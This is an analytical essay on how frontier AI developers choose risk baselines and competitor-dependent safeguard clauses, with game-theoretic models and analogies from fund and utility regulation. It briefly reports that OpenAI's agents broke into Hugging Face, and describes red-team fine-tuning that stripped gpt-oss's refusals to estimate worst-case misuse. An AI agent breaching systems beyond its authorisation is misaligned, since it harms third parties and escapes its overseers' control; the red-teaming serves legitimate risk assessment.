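A developer can stop a reference from moving by putting a date on it. OpenAI did this in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reached the "High" level if it gave novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. ChatGPT came out after that, so a later model couldn't look harmless just because ChatGPT already offered similar help.

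Other companies made different choices. The Frontier Model Forum described several of them in mid-2025:

| Company | Reference | Does it move? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The world in 2023, when assessing a model before safeguards | No |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including open-weights models | Yes |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other companies' frontier models | Yes |
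| Amazon | Other publicly available research or existing tools | Yes, if "tools" includes AI models |

Anthropic also measured the speed of AI research against a fixed past period. One threshold in its May 2025 policy was a model that could cause as much progress in one year as two average years between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic measured progress by effective computation, which combines the computation used in training with improvements in efficiency. It estimated that this had grown about 35-fold a year, so two years of progress would be an increase of 35², or roughly a thousandfold.

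A comparison with the previous year could miss a gradual acceleration. Suppose progress speeds up by 30% each year. After three years, it is

1.3³ = 2.2

times as fast as at the start, which exceeds Anthropic's threshold of twice the old pace. But no year is even close to twice as fast as the year before, so a test with a moving reference would never raise an alarm.

A company that finds a dated reference inconvenient can remove it in the next version of its policy. Companies do revise these policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists Anthropic's as version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's as version 3.0. Anyone who compares a company's assessments over several years therefore has to check whether the reference stayed the same.

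#### Can anyone still measure the old world?

A dated reference also becomes harder to measure over time. A company that wants to know what people could do with the tools of 2021 has to find participants who will work without AI, keep AI answers out of their search results, and hope that years of using AI haven't changed how they work.

The alternative is to estimate the reference from records. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds step-by-step models of how a harm could happen. It first estimates the risk without language models, using the frequency of similar past events, case studies and expert judgment, and then estimates how much language models add to that risk.

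This works best for harms with a long history, such as cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also separates harm without AI from the additional harm that AI enables. It could calibrate its model of cyberattacks with public incident data, but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support a numerical threshold.

Loss of control over an AI system could not happen before AI existed, so the reference risk is zero and any ratio to it is undefined. The difference from the reference is the new system's own risk, so a limit on that difference becomes an absolute limit.

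The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed reference ignores how threats evolve for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment has become much cheaper since 2021, someone comparing today's risk with 2021 may attribute some of the resulting danger to AI. A comparison with today's world *without* AI would avoid this, but nobody can observe that world.

### The case for a moving reference

The strongest reason to use the present as the reference is that a developer deciding whether to release a model can't undo the risk that existing models have already created, so the sensible comparison is between the world with the release and the world without it. If anyone can already download a model that gives detailed help with cyberattacks, withholding an equally capable one may prevent very little harm, and the public would lose any benefits it offers.

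The Frontier Model Forum adds that a company that keeps to an old standard while others ignore it may fall behind, and may be unable to maintain the standard unless the whole industry adopts it. Companies have an interest in making this argument, but it could still be right.

Using the present as the reference doesn't have to produce a bad total. Let *x*₀ be the risk before the first release and *xₙ* the risk after the *n*th. The increases add up to

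(*x*₁ − *x*₀) + (*x*₂ − *x*₁) + … + (*xₙ* − *xₙ*₋₁) = *xₙ* − *x*₀

because all the intermediate levels cancel. If the benefits of each release outweigh the risk it adds, the benefits of the whole series outweigh the total added risk.

Risk can keep growing when a rule treats small increases as zero. Suppose each of ten releases adds 0.9 expected deaths a year, and the rule ignores any increase below one. Every release counts as harmless, but together they add nine expected deaths a year. A company that weighed each 0.9 against the benefits might still approve all ten releases, but it would know the total.

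Weighing each increase in risk against its benefits also has limits. People may refuse to accept more than a certain level of risk whatever the benefits, and a series of increases that are each worthwhile can still add up to more than that level. Releasing a model can also make further releases more likely, in which case the decision to release it adds more risk than the model itself poses.

The increases add up correctly only if each release counts in turn. If several developers each treat the others' models as part of the reference, most of the risk may belong to nobody. The author of *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reasoned that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter objected, using an example with three independent developers. To see why the gap can be larger, suppose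 each has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of two developers causes it is

1 − 0.2² = 96%

and a third raises this to 99.2%. Each of the three can truthfully claim to add just 3.2 percentage points, which is 31 times less than the total. The claim is also easier to make when the others are more dangerous. If they had a 1% chance each, the same reckless developer would be adding about 78 points.

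### Which question does each reference answer?

The references are useful for different decisions, and a model can pass against one while failing against another.

| Reference | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The world at a fixed date | How much has the risk changed since then? | How much of the change is due to AI |
| Today's world without AI | How much risk does AI add in total? | Whether stopping one release would help |
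| Today's world with existing models | How much does this release add? | How much risk has already built up |
| The developer's previous model | How much has this product changed? | Whether the previous model was safe |

A legislature can make rules for all models at once, so it needs to know how much risk they add in total. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but measures it against earlier technologies such as search engines. A developer controls only its own releases, so it has more reason to ask how much risk the next one would add. But it also chooses its policy for a whole series of releases, and for that it needs a fixed reference.

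Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state whether they use a pre-AI or post-AI baseline and disclose more about the factors that affect risk. They also recommend that developers be ready to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. This preparation matters because a model may add little risk compared with today's world but a great deal compared with the world of 2021, and blocking that model would leave most of the danger in place.

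## Should a developer's safeguards depend on competitors' models?

Several AI companies reason similarly about their safeguards. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, they may weaken their own, since people can get the dangerous capability anyway. Other industries rarely use comparisons this way. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

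### What the policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety policies, at least six of which took competitors' models into account.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. Anthropic widened this clause in October 2024. Under the new version, if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI and press the US government to regulate.

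OpenAI added a clause in April 2025. It applies if another developer's model reaches one of OpenAI's two top capability levels, "High" or "Critical", without comparable safeguards. In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company sets four conditions for weakening its safeguards in response:

- It has rigorously confirmed that the situation has changed.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
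- It judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its use of its own safety measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that statement in September 2025, but it could still lower its security for a model whose capabilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon mention competitors only indirectly, by measuring uplift over tools that already exist.

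Meta's test depends most on competitors' models. A model reaches its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide the same attack. If either model were unavailable, the attack could still happen with the other, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues compare this kind of argument to one about a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would cause the disease. Each mine's operator could claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all five operators liable.

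Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They too warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across the industry. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when describing their most important decisions, so outsiders can't predict what a company would do if a rival cut its safeguards.

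### How the policies changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The July 2026 version no longer includes the clause about lowering safeguards, but competitors now affect the policy as a whole. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

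It makes three commitments that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
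- If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall reduction in risk, and will delay if necessary.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay.

These commitments use competitors as a reason to do more. But the second applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless developer releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic may still choose to pause, which it made explicit in an April update (Anthropic, 2026).

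The policy also requires Anthropic to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and what it has done to encourage regulation, if it thinks the industry's total risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The old clause required no such approval, but it was an exception to a promise to keep Anthropic's own risk acceptable, which the new policy no longer makes unconditionally.

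In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, is concerned that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments, but it still prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company wouldn't keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving its author's personal views on the rewrite, adds that earlier versions of the policy had always included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

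OpenAI is revising its policy too. Constantin (2026) reported this in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still applied the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement that contains the competitor clause. The company's recent decisions have gone in the opposite direction from that clause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, describes pausing internal training and holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to meet the company's own safety standards.

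### The companies' case

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic argued that if another developer had already created a serious risk, Anthropic would add little to it. OpenAI argued that a rival's unsafe release would limit what OpenAI's safeguards could achieve.

A careful company's safeguards take staff and computing power, delay releases and sometimes block legitimate users. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to Constantin. Safety can also attract customers and staff, as Williams and colleagues point out, so the net cost may be lower.

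Anthropic now argues more broadly that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This could leave the world less safe than if that developer had continued. Because the argument is about who leads the industry, it could justify continuing even if the company's own models added a substantial risk.

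### When would the total risk stay the same?

Williams and colleagues say the simpler argument works for deliberate misuse only if would-be attackers know about the rival's model, can easily switch to it, and gain no more from having both models than from having one.

Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model. If 60% know that a rival's model will help them and 80% of those manage to switch to it, 480 can already get help. The other 520 can't, and some of them may use the careful company's model. If that company removes its safeguards, the number who can get help could more than double, even though the rival's model is just as capable.

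Switching is probably easy in most cases, but someone used to a chatbot can find a downloadable model hard to run. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths. An attacker could use one model for the steps another does badly.

Accidents are different, because nobody has to look for the most dangerous model. Ordinary users are exposed to whichever one they already use. Imagine that a model with weak safeguards gives seriously harmful medical advice once in a million conversations, and one with strong safeguards once in ten million. A small rival with weak safeguards has 10 million conversations a day, and a large company with strong safeguards has 100 million:

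| Large company's safeguards | Harmful answers from the rival | Harmful answers from the large company | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Weak | 10 | 100 | 110 |

The large company only matches its rival's risk per conversation, but the total risk rises more than fivefold. The risk of losing control of AI systems may also add up across models. If one unsafe model has a 1% chance of causing loss of control, a second could nearly double the risk. Williams and colleagues also worry that escaped models could make each other more dangerous.

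A company also has to know how its rival's model compares with its own. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had crossed a threshold, and it would know less about a rival's model. Rivals may exaggerate what their models can do and keep some safeguards secret, and watching how a model behaves won't reveal every safeguard.

Having several competitors makes a mistake more likely. Suppose five rivals all have equivalent safeguards, but a company has a 10% chance of wrongly judging each one's to be weaker. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is

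1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

and one is enough to trigger the clause.

### How OpenAI compared its open models

OpenAI used comparisons with other models to help decide whether to release gpt-oss. Anyone can download and alter the two gpt-oss models, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested the larger one after trying to make it as dangerous as they could. They removed its tendency to refuse, and trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cyberattacks. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power.

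They then compared the results with several references. In biology, these gave different answers:

| Reference | Result for the altered gpt-oss | What the comparison tells OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the "High" level | One point better on one internal test, worse on the others | Whether gpt-oss is likely to be below "High" |
| Three Chinese open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | How much the release adds to what people can download |
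| Human experts | Better on some tests, worse at finding errors in laboratory protocols | How close it is to expert ability |

In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

In cybersecurity, the only reference was o3, which did at least as well as every version of gpt-oss. But without hints, all the models scored zero on simulated attacks on computer networks. Those zero scores don't show which model is better, though they suggest that none of them was close to running such an attack alone.

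Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but wouldn't substantially advance them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and decided that even the altered model didn't reach "High" in either area. OpenAI released the models in August 2025.

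### How much did the references matter?

Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss additional training that they didn't give the rival open models, so the comparison was unequal. They acknowledge that this understates what an attacker could do with the rival models. It therefore makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them, which works against OpenAI's conclusion. When they compared gpt-oss as released, without browsing, an existing open model scored at or near its level on most biology tests. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show how the models would compare after an attacker had altered all of them.

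The o3 comparison has a different weakness. For biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to estimate what an attacker might achieve by getting round o3's safeguards. The public couldn't use that version, so a model that scores below it may still add to what attackers already have. The comparison is more useful as a link to an absolute limit, since OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High".

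Comparing gpt-oss with a stronger closed model could have justified almost any release. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and treated it as "High" capability in biology. If OpenAI had asked only whether gpt-oss was more capable than its best available product, an open-weight model with "High" capability could have passed without the monitoring and access controls that protect a hosted product.

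How much a model appears to add also depends on when it is released. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for the SecureBio tests. If gpt-oss had been released a year earlier, it would have been compared with weaker open models and would have appeared to add more. It is now part of the reference for later models. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach "High" or "Critical" without any single large step, and they recommend considering absolute risk as well.

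OpenAI did both, which makes its decision easier to defend than one based on the open models alone. But it chose the tests, references and thresholds itself. On a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss was clearly better than all three open rivals, even before the extra training. The conclusion that gpt-oss "doesn't substantially advance the frontier" was therefore a judgment about how much that result should count.

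### Why open models are a special case

Marginal comparison is easier to justify when the reference is freely available and nobody can withdraw it. Williams and colleagues cite *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), as one of the works that brought marginal risk into the AI debate. The EU Code's security exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one relies on the same idea.

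Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) defend the approach for open models in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They argue that a new model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what people can already get cheaply elsewhere. Releasing the model openly also lets outside researchers inspect it, hospitals keep sensitive data on their own computers, and security teams adapt it for defence. Some of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, which develops open models and so has an interest in this conclusion.

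They don't rely on the comparison alone, though. They would suspend any release that crosses an absolute "red line", and they recommend lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones. They also want developers to test what a skilled attacker could do with a model and to review whether small increases across several releases have added up.

Their use of closed models as a reference is less convincing. They suggest intensive checks for an open model that exceeds the best closed ones, and only light checks for one well below them. But a closed model with strong safeguards may give attackers little help, while a somewhat less capable open model could add more risk because people can remove its safeguards. This fits their own point about lower thresholds for open models.

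### A small addition to an enormous risk

The LessWrong commenter's own version of the example with three AI developers adds a detail. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, but whoever builds one first has a 10% chance of having made it safe. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is

0.9 × (1 − 0.2*ⁿ*)

which is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. Any one of the three therefore adds only 2.9 percentage points. If one stops, the risk is still 86.4%. If all three stop, it is zero.

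The example responded to a post whose author had compared AI companies to two careless laboratories, each with a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. Learning about the second laboratory doesn't make the first one's conduct acceptable. That comparison is about whether the conduct is wrong, while the commenter was calculating what one developer could change by stopping. Even if a developer can change little alone, it may still be wrong to treat the risk as acceptable.

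The author suggested in reply that a developer facing such a high chance of killing everyone, itself included, might not want to go first. The problem would then be coordination, because each developer would be willing to stop if the others did. A competitor clause works differently in that case than when developers gain by undercutting each other.

### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers each choose strong or weak safeguards. Strong safeguards cost a developer 3. If one developer has weak safeguards, the resulting harm costs *each* of them 8, through lawsuits, new restrictions and lost trust in AI. If both have weak safeguards, each loses 10. The second weak model adds only 2 because it mostly helps people who could have used the first. One developer's results are:

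| Its own safeguards | Rival has strong safeguards | Rival has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | −3 | −11 |
| Weak | −8 | −10 |

A developer does better by matching its rival's safeguards, whether those are strong or weak. The companies' argument for the clause rests on the weak case. The result is two equilibria, meaning situations in which neither developer gains by changing alone. Both have strong safeguards in the first and weak ones in the second. Both developers prefer the first, but if they end up in the second, neither will switch to strong safeguards on its own.

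Now suppose customers prefer the cheaper and faster product, so a developer with weak safeguards takes business worth 6 from a rival with strong ones:

| Its own safeguards | Rival has strong safeguards | Rival has weak safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | −3 | −17 |
| Weak | −2 | −10 |

Weak safeguards are now better whatever the rival does, and both developers end up at −10 instead of −3.

In general, let *c* be the cost of safeguards, *s* the business that moves to the less careful developer, *d*₁ the loss to each developer from one weak model and *d*₂ the loss from two. Both weak is an equilibrium if

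*c* + *s* ≥ *d*₂ − *d*₁

and both strong is an equilibrium if

*c* + *s* ≤ *d*₁

When the second weak model adds no harm, *d*₂ equals *d*₁, and any cost of strong safeguards makes weak safeguards an equilibrium. When harm grows with the number of users, *d*₂ is larger, and a developer has more reason to keep strong safeguards even if its rival doesn't. In the first table, if each developer lost 13 instead of 10 when both models were weak, strong safeguards would be the better choice even if the rival's were weak.

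These figures include only what the developers lose. The public may lose far more, so an equilibrium that suits both companies can still be bad for everyone else.

#### Does a promise to match help?

In the first table, a developer can simply promise to keep strong safeguards. Its rival then gets −3 if it also keeps strong safeguards and −8 if it doesn't, so it keeps them. A clause that allows matching is unnecessary, and it could let a mistaken judgment move both developers to the worse equilibrium.

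In the second table, the same promise fails because the rival can get −2 by weakening its safeguards. If the first developer were certain to weaken its own at once in response, the rival would be choosing between −3 with both strong and −10 with both weak, so it would stay strong. Matching can therefore deter a rival when competition is intense. But the rival gets −2 until the first developer reacts, so with these numbers it gains by weakening its safeguards if the reaction takes more than seven-eighths of the period.

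The clauses would make a poor threat, and the companies don't present them as one. OpenAI "could" adjust its safeguards, and Anthropic "might" have lowered its own under its old policy, so a rival couldn't be sure that either would. The threat also wouldn't deter a developer that bears none of the harm.

Companies also don't always behave as the second table predicts. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, although this weakened its competitive position and it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI now proposes common standards so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage. If everyone had to follow them, nobody could win business by cutting safeguards, and *s* would fall to zero.

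Such standards would need a shared measure of capability. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with other tests. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

### Does staying "more protective" stop the decline?

OpenAI's condition that its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 60. OpenAI could drop to 61. A rival with the same rule couldn't then go below 60, because it could lower its safeguards only to a level still above OpenAI's. If the measurements are accurate, two developers that follow this rule can't keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other.

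The condition gives less protection against a rival without such a rule. Suppose the rival always stays 5 points below OpenAI to save money, and OpenAI responds each time by moving to 1 point above the rival:

| Round | Rival's score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 85 | 90 |
| 1 | 85 | 86 |
| 2 | 81 | 82 |
| 3 | 77 | 78 |
| 10 | 49 | 50 |

OpenAI is more protective in every round, yet its score falls by 40 points. OpenAI's other conditions might stop this decline. If a gap of 5 points counts as "comparable", the clause wouldn't apply. OpenAI must also judge that each change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, but small steps can pass that test too if OpenAI compares each round only with the one before. Public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders notice the trend.

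Measurement errors can restart the race even between two developers with the same rule. Suppose each overrates its own safeguards by 3 points but measures the other's correctly. If one is at 90, the other can drop to 88 and believe it is at 91. The first can then drop to 86 and believe it is at 89. After ten such moves, the score is down to 70, though each developer believed after every move that it was the more protective one. Williams and colleagues think companies may well make this kind of error, because competition encourages them to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'. OpenAI promises to share information that supports its claim to be more protective, but outsiders can check the claim only if they can also assess the rival's safeguards.

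## What makes a reference hard to game?

Two developers that overrate their own safeguards can both weaken them while each believes it is still the more careful one, because each does its own measuring. Other kinds of gaming depend on the freedom to choose or change the reference. A rule can remove these freedoms in several ways, all of which have drawbacks.

### Let someone else choose the reference

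A reference is harder to game when an outsider chooses it, because the party being limited can't pick a favourable one. The outsider's choice then sets the limit, even if the rules permit a riskier reference.

The SEC goes this far only with funds that track an index. For other funds, it narrows the choice by banning most custom and in-house indexes. French transport rules likewise set conditions but leave the choice to the project team.

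The main drawback of giving every fund the same reference is that it fits some funds poorly. Suppose a regulator measured every share fund against an index with a volatility of 16%, and capped the ratio of the fund's volatility to the index's at 2. A fund of small technology companies with a volatility of 28% would have a ratio of 1.75 without any leverage, so it could add only 14% to its holdings before it reached the cap. A fund of steady utility companies with a volatility of 10% could hold 3.2 times its investors' money and still pass.

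A custom index would fit better, but the law firm Dechert told the SEC that creating, maintaining and overseeing one is expensive. Morningstar suggested allowing custom indexes if their providers followed international principles and disclosed conflicts of interest. The SEC refused. A fund that thinks the test misstates its leverage can still apply for an exemption and propose another way to limit that leverage.

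If the rules leave some choice of reference, making that choice public can help prevent abuse. The SEC planned to make funds name their reference in their annual reports, but dropped the idea because the extra comparison could distract investors from how the fund did against the market. Funds still disclose the reference in a regular public filing, where analysts can check it.

The EU's AI Office could publish a list of approved reference models for each risk instead of reviewing each provider's choice. The office would have to keep the list up to date and know the models well enough to vouch for them, but developers know their own models best. Developers might also try to influence the list or its categories. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game the definitions in any classification scheme to reduce their regulatory burden, and they count this among the unsolved problems of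 AI risk management.

### Add an absolute cap

A rule can require a system to meet a relative cap and an absolute one. If the absolute cap is *A*, the system's risk *x* must satisfy

*x* ≤ min(*k* × *r*, *A*)

A riskier reference raises the relative limit but not the absolute one. The fund with a volatility of 50% passed the relative limit, with a ratio of 1.8 against the index with a volatility of 28%. But its VaR is 32.8%, so it would break an absolute cap of 20%. To meet that cap, it would have to reduce its volatility to 30.5%, whichever reference it used.

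Fund rules usually offer the two tests as alternatives, so a fund on the relative test never faces the 20% cap.

AQR and Dechert asked the SEC for a different combination, in which a fund would pass if its VaR was below *either* 200% of its reference's or 10% of its net assets. They argued that a fund with such a low VaR isn't speculating unduly. The highest VaR a fund could have under each rule would be:

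| Reference's VaR | Relative cap only | Relative cap *and* 20% | Relative cap *or* 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% (low-risk bonds) | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| 10.5% (the 16% index) | 21% | 20% | 21% |
| 18.3% (the 28% index) | 36.7% | 20% | 36.7% |

The SEC rejected the proposal because a bond fund whose reference had a VaR of 1.5% could have had a VaR almost seven times as high. Dechert also suggested a version that capped such funds at 300% of the reference's VaR, but the SEC kept the limit at 200%.

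Requiring both caps stops gaming only when a fund's relative limit would rise above 20%. If the bond fund found a reference with a VaR of 3% instead of 1.5%, its limit would double from 3% to 6%, and the 20% cap would make no difference. The absolute cap also penalizes some honest funds. A fund that holds the small technology companies in the 28% index could increase its holdings by only 9%. In a crisis, even an unleveraged fund could exceed the cap, because the VaR of the S&P 500 has exceeded 20%.

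The larger difficulty is that an absolute cap needs an estimate of absolute risk, and people often use comparisons to avoid making one. But a crude estimate may be enough if the absolute cap is only a backstop. Suppose estimates can be up to ten times too high or too low, and the backstop is set at ten times the tolerable risk. A system at the tolerable level will always pass, and one more than 100 times riskier than that level will always fail. Systems in between could pass or fail, so the relative cap would have to catch them.

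Ziosi and colleagues point out that developers of advanced AI mostly use capability thresholds instead of estimates of harm. These thresholds are easier to test, but they leave out factors such as who might want to misuse a model and how well defended the targets are. OpenAI combined a capability threshold with comparisons when it decided to release gpt-oss.

### Build the reference from other parties' results

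The factory manager whose target depended on last year's output had a reason to limit production. If the target depended on other factories' output instead, producing more would no longer raise the manager's target.

Shleifer (1985), in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, applies this idea to regulated monopolies. If a regulator sets a company's price equal to its costs, the company has little reason to cut them, because every dollar it saves lowers its price by a dollar. In the simplest version of Shleifer's scheme, the price is the average of the costs of identical companies elsewhere, and a separate payment covers the average amount those companies spend on becoming more efficient. A company's own costs affect neither figure, so it keeps everything it saves. Shleifer shows that in equilibrium each company cuts its costs by the efficient amount.

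Suppose three hospitals each spend $10,000 on an operation, and each is paid the average of what the other two spend. If hospital A cuts its cost to $9,000, it is still paid $10,000 and gains $1,000 per operation. The other two are now paid $9,500 and lose $500 per operation, so they have a strong reason to match the cut. Once they do, all three spend and receive $9,000, and the public saves $1,000 per operation.

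Shleifer notes that Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals in a very similar way. It pays a set rate for each type of case, based on average costs across many hospitals.

The scheme is vulnerable to collusion. If the three hospitals agree to report costs of $15,000, each receives $15,000. Because a hospital's report doesn't affect its own payment, it loses no money by exaggerating to help the others. Auditors can make this harder, since a hospital would then have to spend the extra money rather than just report it. Having many hospitals also helps, because more of them have to join the agreement.

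Differences between hospitals also cause problems, because a hospital with sicker patients may lose money however well its managers run it. Shleifer extends the model to account for differences that a regulator can observe, but a hospital may be able to manipulate the adjustment. Leemore Dafny (2005) found in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* that when Medicare changed its rates, hospitals recorded more patients under the diagnoses whose rates had risen most.

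An AI regulator could likewise compare each model with the average of other developers' models. This would stop a developer from picking a weak or dangerous reference, but there are only a few leading developers and their models differ widely. One reckless developer could also raise the limit for the others. If three developers' models had risks of 1, 1 and 7, each careful developer would face an average of 4. A reckless developer would have less effect on a median of many models, but that would require more developers.

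Shleifer's scheme also works less well for setting a pass mark than for setting payments. If every model had to be no riskier than the average of the others, the riskiest would fail unless all were equally risky. With a looser cap, they could all become riskier together and still pass.

### Make honest reporting the best choice

The stadium and the paper mill inflated the past consumption that a grid operator used as their reference. Muthirayan, Kalathil and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanism Design for Demand Response Programs*, let customers state their own normal use, but set the payments so that exaggerating doesn't pay. The simpler of their two schemes has four steps:

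1. Before a shortage, each customer reports how much electricity it intends to use.
2. The company that runs the programme picks some customers at random and asks them to cut back.
3. Those customers earn a reward *w* for each kilowatt-hour they use below their report.
4. The other customers pay a penalty for each kilowatt-hour they use below theirs.

Suppose a customer overstates its normal use by one kilowatt-hour. If the company picks it, which happens with probability *α*, it earns an extra *w*. If not, it must either pay the penalty or waste a kilowatt-hour at the retail price *p*. As long as the penalty is at least *p*, the cheaper choice costs *p*. Exaggerating brings no gain if

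*αw* ≤ (1 − *α*)*p*

which means that *α* can be at most *p*/(*w* + *p*). Understating doesn't help either, because the customer gives up part of its reward and gets nothing in return.

In their example, *p* is 15 cents and *w* is $1.15, so the company can pick each customer at most 11.5% of the time. If it picked them 20% of the time, each extra kilowatt-hour a customer reported would earn them 23 cents on average and cost them 12, so customers would exaggerate as much as they could.

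The scheme also works for a factory that was going to close anyway. If it reports its usual consumption, it will probably have to pay the penalty, so it is better off reporting that it will use nothing.

#### What the honesty costs

The company has to sign up many more customers than it needs in any one shortage. To save 100 kilowatt-hours with customers who can each give up five, it needs 20 of them each time but has to recruit about 173. It must also offer everyone enough to persuade the most reluctant customer. Each kilowatt-hour saved costs $1.51 in the example, compared with a theoretical minimum of $0.71 for schemes of this type.

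In the second scheme, customers also report how much they value their electricity, which determines the smallest reward they would accept. Each customer's reward depends on the other customers' reports, as in an auction where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. This lowers the cost to $0.84.

The proofs assume that customers know exactly how much they will use, value each kilowatt-hour equally up to that amount, and don't collude. For the second scheme, the proofs also assume that customers don't know how the company sorts them into groups. The evidence comes from worked examples and simulations rather than a trial with real customers.

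Real customers can't predict their electricity use exactly, and they may not know what it is worth to them. In *A Minimal Incentive-based Demand Response Program With Self Reported Baseline Mechanism*, Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues (2019) therefore ask customers to report only their expected use, and set a penalty that grows with the square of the error in either direction. This keeps exaggeration small but doesn't eliminate it.

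A simplified version shows why. Suppose the penalty is *v*/2 times the square of the error, and customers don't change their consumption to avoid it. The most profitable exaggeration is then

*αw* / ((1 − *α*)*v*)

With invented values of 10% for *α*, $1 for *w* and 20 cents for *v*, a customer would overstate its use by 0.56 kilowatt-hours. Doubling *v* would halve the overstatement. But an honest customer whose forecasts are typically off by two kilowatt-hours would then pay an average of 80 cents instead of 40 each time the company didn't pick it. Muthirayan, Baeyens and colleagues don't penalize small errors, so that customers don't lose money by joining.

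*A Two-Stage Mechanism for Demand Response Markets* (2022) handles uncertainty differently. Customers report a range of possibilities and their probabilities the day before, then report what happened.

All these schemes work only if somebody can observe the reference at least some of the time. The company leaves most customers alone during a shortage, so it sees what they normally use. An AI regulator could similarly retest a random sample of reference models and fine developers that had overstated their scores. But it couldn't use retesting to check a claim about what today's world would be like without AI.

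### Use a measure that resists manipulation

Some gaming exploits the measure itself. Investors often judge funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is a fund's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by its volatility. A manager with no skill can raise the ratio by selling options, giving up rare large gains in return for a steady fee.

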